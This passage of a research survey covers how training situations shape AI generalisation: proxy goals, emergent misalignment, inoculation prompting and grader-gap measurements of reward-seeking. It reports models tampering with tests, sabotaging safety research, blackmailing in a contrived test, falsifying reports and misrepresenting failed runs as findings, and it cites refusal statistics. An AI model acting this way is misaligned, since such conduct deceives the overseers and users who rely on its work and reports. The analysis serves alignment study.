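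*Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) selects levels by learnability, which avoids the need to estimate regret. Abdel Sadek and colleagues did not test learnability, and it could have a similar blind spot. If a mouse always goes to the dish, its success rate in mazes with the cheese elsewhere is 0, so the mazes' learnability is also 0. Selection would favour these mazes only once the mouse occasionally reached the cheese.

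The learner also influenced the result. In Cheese on a Dish, the agent receives the maze as a stack of grids, each marking the position of one kind of thing. The researchers marked the dish in six grids and the cheese in only one, to make the dish easier to learn. When they marked each in only one grid, all the methods, including domain randomisation, were fairly robust even when distinguishing levels were very rare. So the 1% in the table partly reflects how strongly this learner favoured the dish. The regret-based methods did about as well however many times the dish was marked, which suggests that well-chosen situations can override such a bias.

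### Two assumptions

The method needs a way to produce distinguishing levels, though the designer doesn't have to know the proxy goal. When α was exactly zero, level replay had no distinguishing levels to replay. In Cheese in the Corner, ACCEL's usual edits could add or remove walls and move the mouse but not the cheese, so ACCEL couldn't create any either. When Abdel Sadek and colleagues allowed edits that moved the cheese at random, ACCEL succeeded even with α at zero.

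Letting a program vary everything in a maze is easier than working out which feature the agent is relying on. The method may still depend partly on guessing the problem in advance, because someone has to decide to let the program move the cheese. This limitation is more serious for features that the simulator doesn't represent, since no edit can change them.

The other assumption is that the reward is correct in the distinguishing levels. These are by definition unusual situations, and a reward function written for ordinary ones may well be wrong there. An adversary that searches for high regret would then train the agent to pursue the mistaken reward, much as agents in Garcin and colleagues' experiment learned from the generated levels to ignore the moss.

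In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) study a case where nobody can supply the correct reward. Suppose an engineer labels code as correct or faulty, and a model gets a reward for giving the same label. The model could learn to report whether the code works, or to predict what the engineer would say. Both strategies get full reward when the engineer is right, and they differ only on code with faults too subtle for the engineer to notice.

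Such code is a distinguishing level, but adding it to training would make matters worse, because the engineer would label it wrongly. A model that predicts the engineer's labels would score full marks and have no measured regret, while a model that reports the fault would lose marks.

Friedl and colleagues prove that if the evaluator makes mistakes in training that the model can learn to predict, every model that is fully capable of earning the reward will predict the evaluator instead of reporting its own beliefs. They also prove that if the evaluator would make mistakes only outside training, a training method that does not favour any model over equally capable ones may still produce a model that predicts the evaluator.

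That condition leaves open the possibility that a learner biased towards honest reports would turn out well, though the second result rules out certainty. But the bias would have to come from something other than rewards for the model's answers. An agent trained by its evaluations might also learn to pursue good evaluations for their own sake, which in language models is called reward-seeking.

### When nobody can name the proxy goal

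A designer who suspects that a policy has learned a proxy goal, but can't say which one, could look for it in the policy itself. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) does this with policies that are decision trees, which a person can read as a series of simple tests. One agent learned to cross a grid where the goal was always in the top right corner and the lava never moved. Its tree showed that it had not learned the general task, and it got stuck when the researchers moved the goal or the lava.

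An agent could equally get stuck because it lacks skill, so this is a better example of predicting a failure than of finding a proxy goal. Also, most of the agents described here are large neural networks, which nobody can read in this way.

Another option is to use a program to suggest possible goals. Armstrong and colleagues let their CoinRun agent explore 50 levels with the coin in new places, without reward. Their program compared these with the training levels and produced two candidate reward functions, one for reaching the right-hand end and one for reaching the coin. A person then chose between them by looking at a picture of what each function rewarded. After further training on the chosen function, the agent collected the coin in 71.7% of new levels. When nobody chose and the agent pursued the average of the two, it collected the coin in 65.4%.

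This method reduces the need for a correct reward, because a person made one choice instead of scoring every new level. It still needs levels that distinguish the two candidates, since the program could separate them only after seeing coins in new places. The method is also proprietary, and the test covered one game in which the proxy was already well known.

### Predicting the goal from the training history

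If two goals fit the training levels equally well, it would still be useful to know which one the agent will learn. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained agents to reach an object in a maze, such as a red cross. They then trained some of the agents on a different object. Finally, they tested every agent on 276 pairs of objects to see which object in each pair it preferred.

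These preferences were largely consistent, although nothing in training required them to be. Brown and Young gave each object a single score for each agent, and in about 90% of held-out pairs, the scores correctly predicted which object the agent would choose more often. Shape usually mattered more than colour. After the second stage, agents still favoured features of their first object, even if the second object lacked them.

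To predict preferences from the training alone, Brown and Young treat an object's value as the sum of the values of its features. Training on an object raises its value towards a target, and the features that the network learns most easily gain the most. In a simplified version of the model without confusion between features, the value of feature i rises by

(target − object's current value) × sᵢ² / (sum of s² over the object's features)

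where sᵢ is the feature's salience, or how readily the network learns to value it. Suppose the target is 4, every shape has a salience of 2, every colour has a salience of 1, and all values start at zero. Training on a red cross gives red a value of 4 × 1/5 = 0.8 and the cross shape a value of 4 × 4/5 = 3.2. The agent would then choose a blue cross over a red ring.

If the second stage trains the agent on a red ring, the object starts with a value of 0.8 because it is red, so only 3.2 remains. Red rises by 0.64 to 1.44, and the ring shape rises to 2.56. The cross shape stays at 3.2. Offered a blue cross and a blue ring, the agent would choose the cross, although its latest training rewarded only rings. An agent trained only on the red ring would choose the ring.

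The full model has 57 parameters, shared by all 298 agents. After Brown and Young fitted it only to agents with one stage of training, it predicted the preferences of agents with two. It also predicted the preferences of agents whose training levels contained a second, unrewarded object after being fitted only to agents whose levels had none. A version that ignored the order of the stages did almost as well, so the model may not yet capture the effects of order properly.

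This helps a designer predict behaviour more than the experiments on variety did, but all the agents used one type of network in one kind of maze, and each was trained only once, so the saliences may not apply elsewhere. When Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line and then offered it a yellow gem and a red line, it went for the gem 89% of the time, choosing colour over shape.

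## Do varied training scenarios teach good conduct or the pursuit of reward?

Suppose developers reward a language model for admitting uncertainty to a patient, retracting a false citation in a legal brief and pointing out missing data in a lab report. The model could learn to be honest, including in other situations, or it could learn to work out what each grader rewards and supply it. Both habits would earn full marks in training, as reaching the coin and running right did in CoinRun. They would lead to different behaviour where the grader makes mistakes, rewards something other than honesty or is absent.

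### Rewarding good conduct in a twentieth of training

The best evidence that varied scenarios teach good conduct comes from OpenAI. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) replaced 5% of a realistic mixture of reinforcement learning tasks with conversations that test fifteen "beneficial traits", including truthfulness, fairness, caution about risks and corrigibility (staying open to correction).

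A language model wrote each conversation from a description of one trait and one of twelve domains, such as law, education or engineering. In one example, a user has 50 minutes to make the lights on 620 warehouse robots look brighter for a visitor. This requires new firmware, and most of the robots are in the middle of a job. Each conversation has its own marking criteria, which in this case favour choosing the lowest-risk plan that would work and acknowledging what could still go wrong.

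The researchers compared the resulting model with one trained from the same starting point, with the same amount of computing, on only the standard mixture. On new conversations of the same kind, the trait-trained model scored 0.61 and the comparison model 0.41. The trait-trained model also did better on 44 of 53 other tests, which covered deception, safety, health and reward hacking (getting a high score in a way the designer didn't intend, such as tampering with the tests that check a program). The average gain was 9.1 percentage points. Thirty of the improvements were statistically significant, as were three declines.

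The paper's error bars reflect variation among test samples but not random differences between training runs, which D'Amour and colleagues found could greatly affect behaviour outside the training distribution.

In another run, the 5% consisted entirely of health conversations. This model beat the comparison model on 17 of 19 tests, most of which had little to do with health. Its score for not cheating on impossible coding tasks rose from 0.14 to 0.40, though it still cheated often. Its score on a broad test of misalignment rose from 0.84 to 0.88, which could easily be chance. When the researchers left out health and science, the model still improved on health tests.

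So good conduct spread to domains that training had not covered. It transferred much more widely than the skills Xi and colleagues studied, where a model trained in one environment gained little in the others. This spread also means that the variety of domains can't have produced most of the effect.

### The same conversations with a different reward

Jagadeesh and colleagues trained a control model to separate the effect of the situations from that of the reward. They used the same conversations in the same 5% of training, but rewarded general helpfulness and following instructions. The control model did not improve significantly on any of ten representative tests, while the model rewarded for the traits improved significantly on seven.

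Practice in difficult conversations evidently did little unless the designers rewarded the right behaviour. The difficult conversations may still have been necessary, because a grader has little chance to reward honesty in a conversation with no temptation to mislead anyone. Nobody tested this by applying the trait rewards to ordinary conversations. The trait and helpfulness rewards may also have differed in precision, since the trait criteria were specific to each conversation and the helpfulness reward was generic.

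Part of the improvement came with more refusals. The trait-trained model refused 23.9% of requests in the alignment tests and 2.7% of everyday requests, compared with 13.2% and 1.5% for the comparison model. But the trait-trained model still did better on 19 of 20 tests when the researchers counted only the cases where neither model refused, so refusals don't explain all of the improvement.

The model might also have learned to behave well when it recognises a test. Sixteen of the 53 tests used data from real conversations with OpenAI's products, which would be harder to recognise as tests. The trait-trained model did better on 14 of these, but by only 3.6 points on average. Some of the larger gains on the other tests could therefore depend on the model recognising that it is being tested, though real conversations might leave less room for improvement.

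### Good conduct under pressure

To see how firmly the traits had taken hold, Jagadeesh and colleagues added instructions that told each model to play a harmful character. The scores are averages over five health and mental health tests:

| Instruction | Comparison model | Trait-trained model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.395 | 0.455 |
| Give bad medical guidance | 0.144 | 0.336 |
| Give harmful mental health responses | 0.184 | 0.423 |
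| Give careful medical guidance | 0.483 | 0.548 |

The trait-trained model resisted the harmful instructions much better than the other model did but responded to the helpful one about as much, so it had not just become worse at following instructions.

The researchers then trained models to give bad medical advice. On a set of general alignment questions, the score fell by 0.07 for a model that had been through trait training and by 0.46 for one that had not been through any reinforcement learning. On HealthBench, a test of medical answers, the scores fell by similar amounts, 0.31 and 0.35. Because the comparison model had no reinforcement learning, the difference on the alignment questions may not be due to trait training specifically. Jagadeesh and colleagues acknowledge that a lot of reinforcement learning of any kind might make a model's existing behaviour harder to change.

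OpenAI has not published enough about its training data for others to repeat the experiment exactly, so Samyani and Jozdien (2026), in *Beneficial Trait RL*, tried it with open models and their own conversations. On GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, they reproduced the main results, including the spread to domains outside the training data and the resistance to harmful characters. Results on two other models were much weaker. Samyani and Jozdien suspect that their conversations weren't good enough to teach these models much, and that newer models had less room to improve. If so, even the most encouraging result in this area depends on the model as well as the data.

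### Bad conduct spreads too

The OpenAI experiment was partly a response to earlier evidence that narrow training can spread bad behaviour. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding examples whose answers contained security flaws that the user had not requested and was not told about. The model then gave misaligned answers to selected questions unrelated to code about 20% of the time, saying, for instance, that AI should enslave humans. The original model gave no misaligned answers to these questions.

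The similarity between the test questions and the training data would not have predicted this result. One explanation is that a language model learns to imitate many kinds of character from its initial training text, and later training selects among them. Someone who slips security flaws into a stranger's program is probably malicious in other ways, so training on answers that contain such flaws makes a malicious character more likely in general. By the same reasoning, rewarding an honest answer about a medical study would favour an honest character.

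This explanation implies that different kinds of good behaviour should rise and fall together. Jagadeesh and colleagues tested this on a range of OpenAI models and found that scores on different alignment tests were only weakly correlated, with an average rank correlation of 0.107. A single underlying factor accounted for 28% of the variation, compared with at most about 21% expected by chance. There seems to be a general factor, but most of the variation between models is more specific.

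The unwanted behaviour can also arise from reinforcement learning, without anyone writing bad examples. MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) gave models facts about reward hacks and then trained them in environments where they could cheat. The models learned to cheat and, at about the same point in training, began to misbehave in other ways, including trying to sabotage safety research. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* describes similar effects in Olmo-7b, a small open model, and more misalignment when the model reasoned about its cheating.

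Removing the offending situations from training does not always remove the bad behaviour. Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, studied a version of Google's Gemini that had learned by imitating another model's answers. It had odd habits, such as confusion about the date and a willingness to blackmail someone in a contrived test. For some small sets of training prompts, having a different model write the answers removed both habits, while deleting the prompts did not.

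This makes more sense if the answers left after deletion carry traces of the model that wrote them than if each habit comes from a few bad examples. Deleting answers would then remove only some of the evidence for the old habit, while new answers would teach a different one. Engels and Nanda still don't know which features of the data pass on the habits.

### Asking for the bad behaviour

Betley and colleagues found that the wider misalignment did not appear when the user asked for insecure code for a computer security class. The answers still contained flaws, but a helpful assistant would have a reason to write them.

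Inoculation prompting turns this into a training method. Wichers and colleagues (2025) told models to misbehave during training, and found that they were then less likely to misbehave in tests without that instruction. Suppose a model is learning from programs that pass their tests by cheating. If the prompt is "solve this problem", the model learns to cheat when asked to solve a problem. If the prompt is "make the tests pass, even by cheating", it can learn to write the same programs by following the instruction. An obedient model would already be fairly likely to cheat in response to that prompt, so training is less likely to change how it behaves without the instruction. MacDiarmid and colleagues found that a version of this method also reduced the misalignment that spread from reward hacking.

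The result complicates what OpenAI's control seemed to imply about situations and reward. In that control, changing the reward changed how the model generalised, although the conversations stayed the same. Changing only the prompt, while keeping the same bad answers, also changes how the model generalises. The prompt is part of the situation, so this is a case of steering generalisation through the choice of situations, even though the chosen situations look worse than the ones they replace.

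This approach requires the designer to know which bad behaviour to ask for. It could also leave the model willing to cheat whenever a user asks, which may or may not be acceptable.

### Why variety could favour reward-seeking

The wider habit discussed so far has been a kind of character, good or bad, but it could also be reward-seeking. *Physics of RL*, a 2026 blog post, uses a toy model to argue that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely to become dominant.

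In the toy model, a language model can approach each environment in two ways. It can think about what the grader rewards and act on that, or it can rely on a local skill, such as a rule of thumb for one type of puzzle. Its expected reward is

R = p × s + (1 − p) × l

where p is the probability that it thinks about the grader, s is its average reward when it does, and l is its average reward when it uses the local skill. Practice improves both skills, and either can eventually earn full marks. So nothing about the task forces the model to become a reward-seeker.

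A simplified version with made-up numbers shows why variety matters. Suppose the model thinks about the grader in only 1% of attempts, but does better when it does, with s = 0.5 and l = 0.3. If training follows the slope of R, and all the learning rates are equal, then one step of practice in one environment gives

push towards thinking about the grader = p × (1 − p) × (s − l) = 0.01 × 0.99 × 0.2 ≈ 0.002

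push towards a better local skill = (1 − p) × l × (1 − l) = 0.99 × 0.3 × 0.7 ≈ 0.21

With one environment, training strengthens the local skill about 100 times as much. The skill soon works as well as thinking about the grader, so that habit loses its advantage and stays rare.

Now suppose there are more environments, that local skills don't transfer between them, and that thinking about the grader transfers completely. Each local skill gets a push only from its own environment, but the habit gets one from all of them:

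| Environments | Push on the general habit | Push on each local skill |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.002 | 0.21 |
| 10 | 0.02 | 0.21 |
| 100 | 0.2 | 0.21 |
| 1,000 | 2 | 0.21 |

At 100 environments, the model learns the habit as fast as the local skills. As the habit becomes more common, it gets more practice, so its advantage grows and it eventually dominates. If the total amount of training is fixed, adding environments reduces the practice in each one. The model then learns the local skills more slowly instead of learning the habit faster, but the ratio of the two learning speeds is the same.

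If the model initially thought about the grader in only 0.1% of attempts, it would take about 1,000 environments to reach the same balance. *Physics of RL* reports this kind of relationship from its simulations. The rarer reward-seeking is at the start, the more environments are needed for it to prevail, and the boundary between where it does and doesn't prevail is close to a straight line on a log-log plot.

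The prediction assumes that thinking about the grader gives better results on average, or at least improves quickly with practice, and that it transfers at least as well as local skills do. If it scored worse and didn't improve quickly, more environments would only get rid of it faster. The toy model also assumes that getting better at a task by thinking about the grader doesn't improve the local skills, or the reverse, which the post calls "probably pretty unrealistic". It also ignores penalties for long reasoning. If training included one, a model that knew how to do a task might do better without considering its grader. A commenter wanted the toy model to include a penalty for skills. That could favour reward-seeking if one general skill replaced many local ones, or count against it if it still needed the local skills.

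Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with co-authors from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, sets out a formal framework for measuring the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. The researchers checked it on several models and training set-ups. Arguments about these pressures have so far been mostly qualitative, and the researchers hope such measurements will make it possible to test them.

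### Other habits are general too

Habits other than reward-seeking also transfer. A comment on *Physics of RL* gives the example of arithmetic, which is useful in many environments and doesn't involve graders. Trying to do what the user wants is also useful almost everywhere. The argument from variety explains why training might favour a general habit over a collection of local tricks, but not which general habit it will favour.

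Whether varied training scenarios teach good conduct or the pursuit of reward depends partly on how often the grader is wrong. Suppose 95 of 100 environments reward what the user wants, and the other five reward the model when its program passes tests that the model can tamper with. For simplicity, assume the tasks in those five can't be done honestly. A model that always does what the user wants earns an average reward of 0.95, and one that always does what the grader rewards earns 1. Each model behaves the same way in every environment, so adding more environments in the same proportions doesn't narrow the gap. Correcting the five graders would give both models the same average reward.

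Inoculation prompting could also make them equal without correcting the graders. If the prompt in those five environments said that tampering was allowed, a model that does what the user wants could tamper too and score 1. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* similarly argues that the method can help good motives earn nearly as much reward as the alternatives. It also treats reward-seeking as one of several motives that training might favour equally, and says it is far from certain that any of them will arise.

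When the two habits earn the same reward, the rich-get-richer effect would favour whichever was more common at the start. Geodesic therefore focuses its research on training before reinforcement learning.

### Measuring whether a model sides with its grader

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) found some direct evidence that reward-seeking grows during training, in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, a joint project of Apollo Research and OpenAI. In one simple example of reward-seeking, a model from late in a training run was asked for a random odd number, but the prompt also contained what looked like stray data about a grader that rewarded even numbers. The model reasoned that it should give an even number, and answered 4.

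Examples like this are hard to turn into a measurement, because a model may not accept claims in a prompt as true, or may reason about its grader without mentioning it in its output. Højmark and colleagues therefore changed the model's beliefs by training it on invented articles, papers and textbook pages that described its grader's preferences as established fact.

Teaching a single belief wouldn't be enough. If a model reads that graders like list comprehensions, a compact way of writing loops in Python, it might use more of them just because it has read so much about them, or because it assumes users like them too. So the researchers trained two copies of the model on opposite stories. In one, the grader prefers list comprehensions and another authority, such as the user or OpenAI's leadership, prefers ordinary loops. In the other, the preferences are reversed. The measure is

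grader gap = rate of comprehensions when the grader prefers them − rate when the grader prefers loops

Suppose the first copy uses comprehensions 70% of the time and the second 30%. The gap is 40 points, so the model tends to follow the grader. If it followed the other authority to the same extent, the gap would be −40 points, and if it followed neither, the gap would be about zero.

The method passed a reasonable test. The grader gap for list comprehensions was 86 points in a version of gpt-oss-120b that Redwood Research had trained to hack its rewards, compared with 33 in the ordinary version. The researchers also trained one model to please the user, one to please the grader and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, each model favoured the authority it had learned to please.

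They then applied the method to versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of one training run, which was meant to improve capabilities and included no safety training. Later versions favoured the grader more, over both users and developers. When the choice was between two other authorities, the gap stayed small and changed less, so the later versions had not simply become more responsive to the invented documents in general.

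The same thing happened with honesty. In one test, the model has to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, and then finds that it can't finish the task without it. Some copies had learned that graders reward finishing at any cost and that OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and others had learned the reverse. What they had learned made little difference to how often the early version of o3 behaved honestly, but a large difference for the late version. A second test, where the model could avoid bad consequences by falsifying reports to a regulator, gave a similar result.

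These measurements concern the amount of reinforcement learning, not its variety. The versions of o3 came from one run, and Højmark and colleagues did not compare it with a run on fewer kinds of task. Their results fit the prediction that general habits spread, but also the simpler idea that a model gets better at satisfying graders the longer it is trained.

The effect may not be universal either. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) looked for it in Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find it. *Tracing eval awareness emergence through training of OLMo 3* reports that, in the same family of models, about three more weeks of reinforcement learning roughly doubled how often the model mentioned that it might be in a test. Apparently, a model can become more aware of being evaluated without siding more with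 its grader.

### Do the two results conflict?

OpenAI's two studies may seem to conflict because they rewarded different things. The o3 run was aimed at capabilities, while Jagadeesh and colleagues gave part of their reward for honesty and caution. Reinforcement learning could easily make a model more reward-seeking in the first case and more honest in the second.

Jagadeesh and colleagues tested how models behave, while Højmark and colleagues tested whether behaviour changes with beliefs about the grader. A model could do well on most of the 53 tests because it had learned that graders reward honesty. Some results would then be a little surprising, especially that rewards in health conversations reduced cheating on coding tasks, where cheating passes the tests. But a model that seeks reward might have learned from the health conversations that graders look for honesty, and expect the same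 when it writes code.

The obvious experiment is to measure the grader gap in a model before and after trait training. If the model's honesty no longer depended on what it believed about the grader after training, the case that the training teaches good conduct would be much stronger. Neither study includes this experiment, though the open models that Samyani and Jozdien trained would be convenient for it.

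If the model were a reward-seeker, choosing different training situations would help less than it did against the proxy goals in mazes. Those goals lost reward as soon as the cheese moved, but a model that pursues reward and judges its grader correctly has no regret in any level, so searching for high-regret levels would turn up nothing to correct.

The exceptions are levels where the model is mistaken about the grader. The model that answered 4 would lose reward if the real grader wanted an odd number. Training on such cases might teach it to ignore notes about graders and do what the user asked, or it might teach it to judge more carefully which grader is real. Højmark and colleagues worry about the second possibility, that training against bad behaviour could change a model's beliefs about what earns reward but not its preferences.

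## Can the situations that matter be put into training at all?

Choosing levels that expose a proxy goal works only if a person or program can produce those levels, and every other way of choosing situations has a similar limit. Training can't include a situation that nobody anticipated or that no simulator can reproduce, and it probably won't include one that nobody had a reason to build. Including a situation may also achieve little if the model can tell that it is staged. Money and better simulators would help with some of these problems much more than with others.

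### A world too large to anticipate

Richard Sutton and his former student Khurram Javed think training can never cover enough of the world, because the world is massively more complex than any agent in it. They call this the big world hypothesis. In Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, an interview about their new company, Oak Lab, Sutton called the hypothesis obvious, because the world contains many other agents. An agent therefore has to rely on rough approximations, and the best one depends on which part of the world the agent is in.

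Suppose a learner that can only fit straight lines has to approximate the curve y = x² between x = 0 and x = 4. The single line with the smallest average squared error is y = 4x − 2.67, which is off by as much as 2.67. If the learner instead handles one unit of x at a time and refits its line whenever it moves to the next unit, it is never off by more than 0.17.

A learner that could represent its whole world would not need to keep refitting, so the argument requires a world that stays too complex for any learner, however large. Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues (2025) try to make this precise in *The World Is Bigger!*. Earlier formal versions set an explicit limit on the learner's capacity, and the choice of limit can be arbitrary. Theirs treats the learner as part of the environment it is learning about, which constrains it whatever its capacity.

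Sutton and Javed conclude that an agent should keep learning after release. Today's language models keep the same weights while people use them, and developers try to prepare them in advance, partly with synthetic data. Sutton considers this a big mistake, because a small program can generate only a small world. That world won't include the wear in a particular robot's motors, or what the investors in a meeting are thinking. Javed adds that people have to decide which synthetic data is good. To train a drone to fly by echolocation, as bats do, a developer would first need experts to work out what the data should look like. A drone that learned from its own flights could learn without those experts.

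The interviewer, Sonya Huang, objected that several newer self-driving car companies had trained mainly in simulation, with good results. Javed answered that large teams of engineers must have built those simulators, found where they differed from real roads, and corrected them. Javed would rather have the agent learn its own simulator and correct it from experience. This argument is mostly about the engineering effort. The engineers did get enough of real road conditions into training for the cars to drive, even if, as Sutton said, something unexpected will still happen.

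If an agent kept learning after release, its designer would also lose control of the training distribution, because users and events would determine what the agent practised. An agent that passed its tests in January would have changed somewhat by June. Continued learning may well be the best way to raise performance in unforeseen situations, but it would make the agent's behaviour harder to predict.

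Patel's June 2026 essay, *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, describes AI companies' bet that they don't need to anticipate every situation. They reason that if a model learns to do millions of checkable tasks in thousands of varied environments, it should acquire general problem-solving skills, such as making progress on an open-ended task for weeks despite errors and ambiguity. A model that has learned to notice and correct its own mistakes wouldn't need training on every mistake it might make.

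The evidence for this bet is mixed. Wide training has mostly improved performance on related tasks. But the best models can now work out the rules of unfamiliar puzzle games, and they get better at an obscure board game by taking notes, with no change to their weights. When Huang raised this kind of learning, Sutton repeated that the weights never change. He is right, but that matters less if taking notes can partly substitute for changing the weights.

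Developers can also see where a released model fails, build environments that train the missing skill, and include them in the next model's training. Javed would object that this process still depends on people. The repairs to KataGo show that fixing known failures can leave similar ones in place. But this slow process may be good enough for ordinary failures.

If Sutton and Javed are right, no budget would remove this obstacle completely, because a bigger simulator would still be tiny compared with the world. How much the obstacle matters depends on how often unforeseen situations require a skill the model lacks, rather than a new use of one it has.

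### Where the simulator is wrong

Roboticists call a related problem the sim-to-real gap, which is the loss of performance when a policy trained in a simulator has to act in the real world. Lee (2026), in *This robotics concept helps explain the jaggedness of frontier capabilities*, contrasts walking with hammering. The robotics company Figure trained a robot to walk in simulation, collecting what it called years' worth of demonstrations in a few hours, and the real robot then walked without further adjustment. The head of another robotics company explained that walking is easier because "the floor doesn't do anything." Hammering is harder to simulate because the hammer moves in the hand, and the simulator has to get all the forces and friction right.

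Even a small error in a simulator can matter a lot, because training selects whatever scores best in it. Suppose a simulator estimates how often each of ten ways of swinging a hammer drives the nail in. It is right about nine of them, the best of which works 80% of the time. But it underestimates how much the handle slips in the tenth, so it rates that swing at 95% when the true figure is 30%, and training will select it.

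Lee's own example is less conclusive. In a 2017 experiment, a simulated hand that learned by trial and error ended up holding its hammer awkwardly. This shows that trial and error can produce a strange technique in a simulator, but not that the technique would fail on a real robot.

Domain randomisation partly helps when the designer doesn't know how slippery the handle is, but only with features the simulator includes. Lee thinks nobody can yet simulate a rope, a balloon or a half-full glass of wine, let alone a person or an animal, well enough to train a robot. The alternatives are to have people demonstrate the task or to let a clumsy robot practise in the real world, and both are much slower and more expensive.

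Lee uses the same idea to explain why language models have improved so unevenly. Go, programming and mathematics have very small gaps. The rules of Go are exact, a program does the same thing in training as in use, and a computer can check a proof written in the formal language Lean. But most office work involves other people, who are almost impossible to simulate. Unlike many people, Lee therefore doesn't expect AI to massively disrupt other professions in 2027 or 2028.

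KataGo's defeats suggest that even Go has a larger gap between training and real play than Lee allows. KataGo's training reproduced the rules perfectly but not every opponent. This fits Lee's broader point, since the missing part was another player's behaviour. Programming has a similar gap, because what a customer wants from a program is less exact than the language it is written in. A researcher told Epoch AI that many solutions may pass a coding task's automatic tests, although some are better engineered than others.

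Epoch AI's tests of models on its own work show that models with good benchmark scores can still be far from able to do a job. Mantell and Stewart (2026) describe the October round in *The Epoch Brief*. Six models attempted 11 tasks, including designing graphics, researching data centres and planning experiments. Each model had its own workspace and Google account, and about as much background information as a new employee. It got one attempt at each task, with no human help.

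*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the best two models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average, where 100% would mean that Epoch AI could hand the task over. The models may have met the easier requirements first, so they may have been less than two thirds of the way there. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set such a low limit on how much the models it was testing could write that 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented the missing answers as an important finding about those models.

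None of the six models in the November round met the standard on any task. Two of them, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, were roughly tied at the top of Epoch AI's index of benchmark results. But Hong found that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 17 points lower than Claude Fable 5.2 on the work itself, a difference no one could have predicted from the benchmarks alone.

These results support Lee's conclusion more than they support his explanation. The tasks were mostly solitary computer work, which a developer could copy fairly closely, and the models still fell short. They did better on well-defined tasks such as coding and data analysis than on tasks that needed judgement, which suggests that scoring the work is as much of an obstacle as simulating the workplace. The gap can also close for particular tasks, as it did when Epoch AI dropped a basic chart-making task from the test because Fable 5.1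 usually produced an acceptable chart at the first attempt.

Better simulators should close much of the gap between simulated and real hammers and ropes, and paying people to demonstrate a task can make up for a poor simulator. People are harder to simulate. A developer can approximate a typical customer, perhaps with another language model, but a particular customer's wishes are part of the big world that Sutton and Javed describe.

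### Who chooses the environments

Even if developers could simulate a situation well, someone has to consider it worth the effort to build. In *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, Sutskever told Patel that developers didn't have to choose their data in pre-training, because they used all the text they could get, but they do have to choose what to train on in reinforcement learning. He had heard that all the companies have teams that only produce new environments. These teams want the next model to score well at release, so they look at the benchmarks and ask what training would help. Sutskever thinks this often happens inadvertently.

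Training a model on tasks that resemble a benchmark makes its score less useful for predicting how well it will do real work. Suppose a benchmark contains 500 repairs to well-known programs, and a developer builds 5,000 training tasks that resemble them. The benchmark's questions may still be new to the model, but they now come from nearly the same distribution as its training data, and a real programmer's work may not. A higher score then shows that the model has generalised to similar repairs, which is a much weaker result than the benchmark's designers wanted.

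Sutskever was partly reporting what others had said, but Epoch AI's interviews with 18 people in the business suggest something similar. The founder of a company that builds environments said AI labs concentrate on "what's valuable and what is quantifiable". That doesn't always mean copying a benchmark. Demand was growing fastest for routine office tasks, such as filing expense reports and updating customer records, which have obvious commercial value and are easy to check.

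Training needs a great many attempts at a task, as well as a way to check the results. In an essay, Patel calls a task "grindable" if a model can repeat it many times without much time or many resources, and he considers this just as important as verifiability. Suppose a developer wants 64 attempts at each task. If the task is to fix a program and takes ten minutes, the developer can make 64 copies of the program and have all the results in ten minutes. Winning a contract over six months of meetings is just as easy to check, but the developer would need 64 customers and half a year, and no two attempts would begin in the same position.

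So the training distribution will tend to contain many examples of tasks that are easy to repeat and few of other tasks, even if developers ignore benchmarks entirely. Some of the missing experience already exists, because models work on long projects for their users. Patel complains that labs are "throwing away the most valuable data" by not learning from this experience, which is close to Sutton and Javed's case for learning in deployment.

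Money would remove much of this obstacle. Epoch AI reports that a copy of a website costs about $20,000, a faithful copy of a product as complex as Slack can cost around $300,000, and individual tasks mostly cost between $200 and $2,000. These sums are small for the leading companies. OpenAI, for example, expected to spend around $19 billion on computing for research and development in 2026.

But the people Epoch AI interviewed found quality harder to get than funding. Contractors need supervision, graders need many rounds of checking before models stop exploiting their flaws, and one researcher said that many of the copied websites were too buggy to be useful. More money also won't change which tasks developers want unless developers judge their models by something other than the familiar benchmarks. A few tasks are limited by time, since no simulator can show how a real customer relationship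 will turn out in ten years.

### Scenarios that look staged

Some of the most important situations would be dangerous to practise for real. Developers train a language model mostly on conversations and modest tasks, and hope that the good conduct it learns will carry over to much bigger decisions. A more direct proposal is to include those decisions in training. Developers would give the model scenarios in which it could evade human control, gain a great deal of power, or reconsider its own goals, and would reward the conduct they want.

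The proposal would add new kinds of decision to training and present each one in many settings, with different characters, lengths and irrelevant details. Varying the settings should make the model less likely to associate good conduct with only one sort of story. Such scenarios might need to make up only a small share of training. OpenAI devoted 5% of conversations to beneficial traits, which is an encouraging precedent, although most of those conversations involved more ordinary stakes.

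The obvious objection is that the scenarios look artificial. A language model that does routine office work and then finds an unguarded copy of its own weights has good reason to suspect a test. If it behaves well, training may reinforce good conduct in general, or only good conduct when someone might be checking. A model could have learned to represent "honest" and "honest when someone can tell" separately, and training on a staged scenario rewards both equally. A scenario that the model recognises as a test is therefore no longer a distinguishing level, in the terms used for the mazes.

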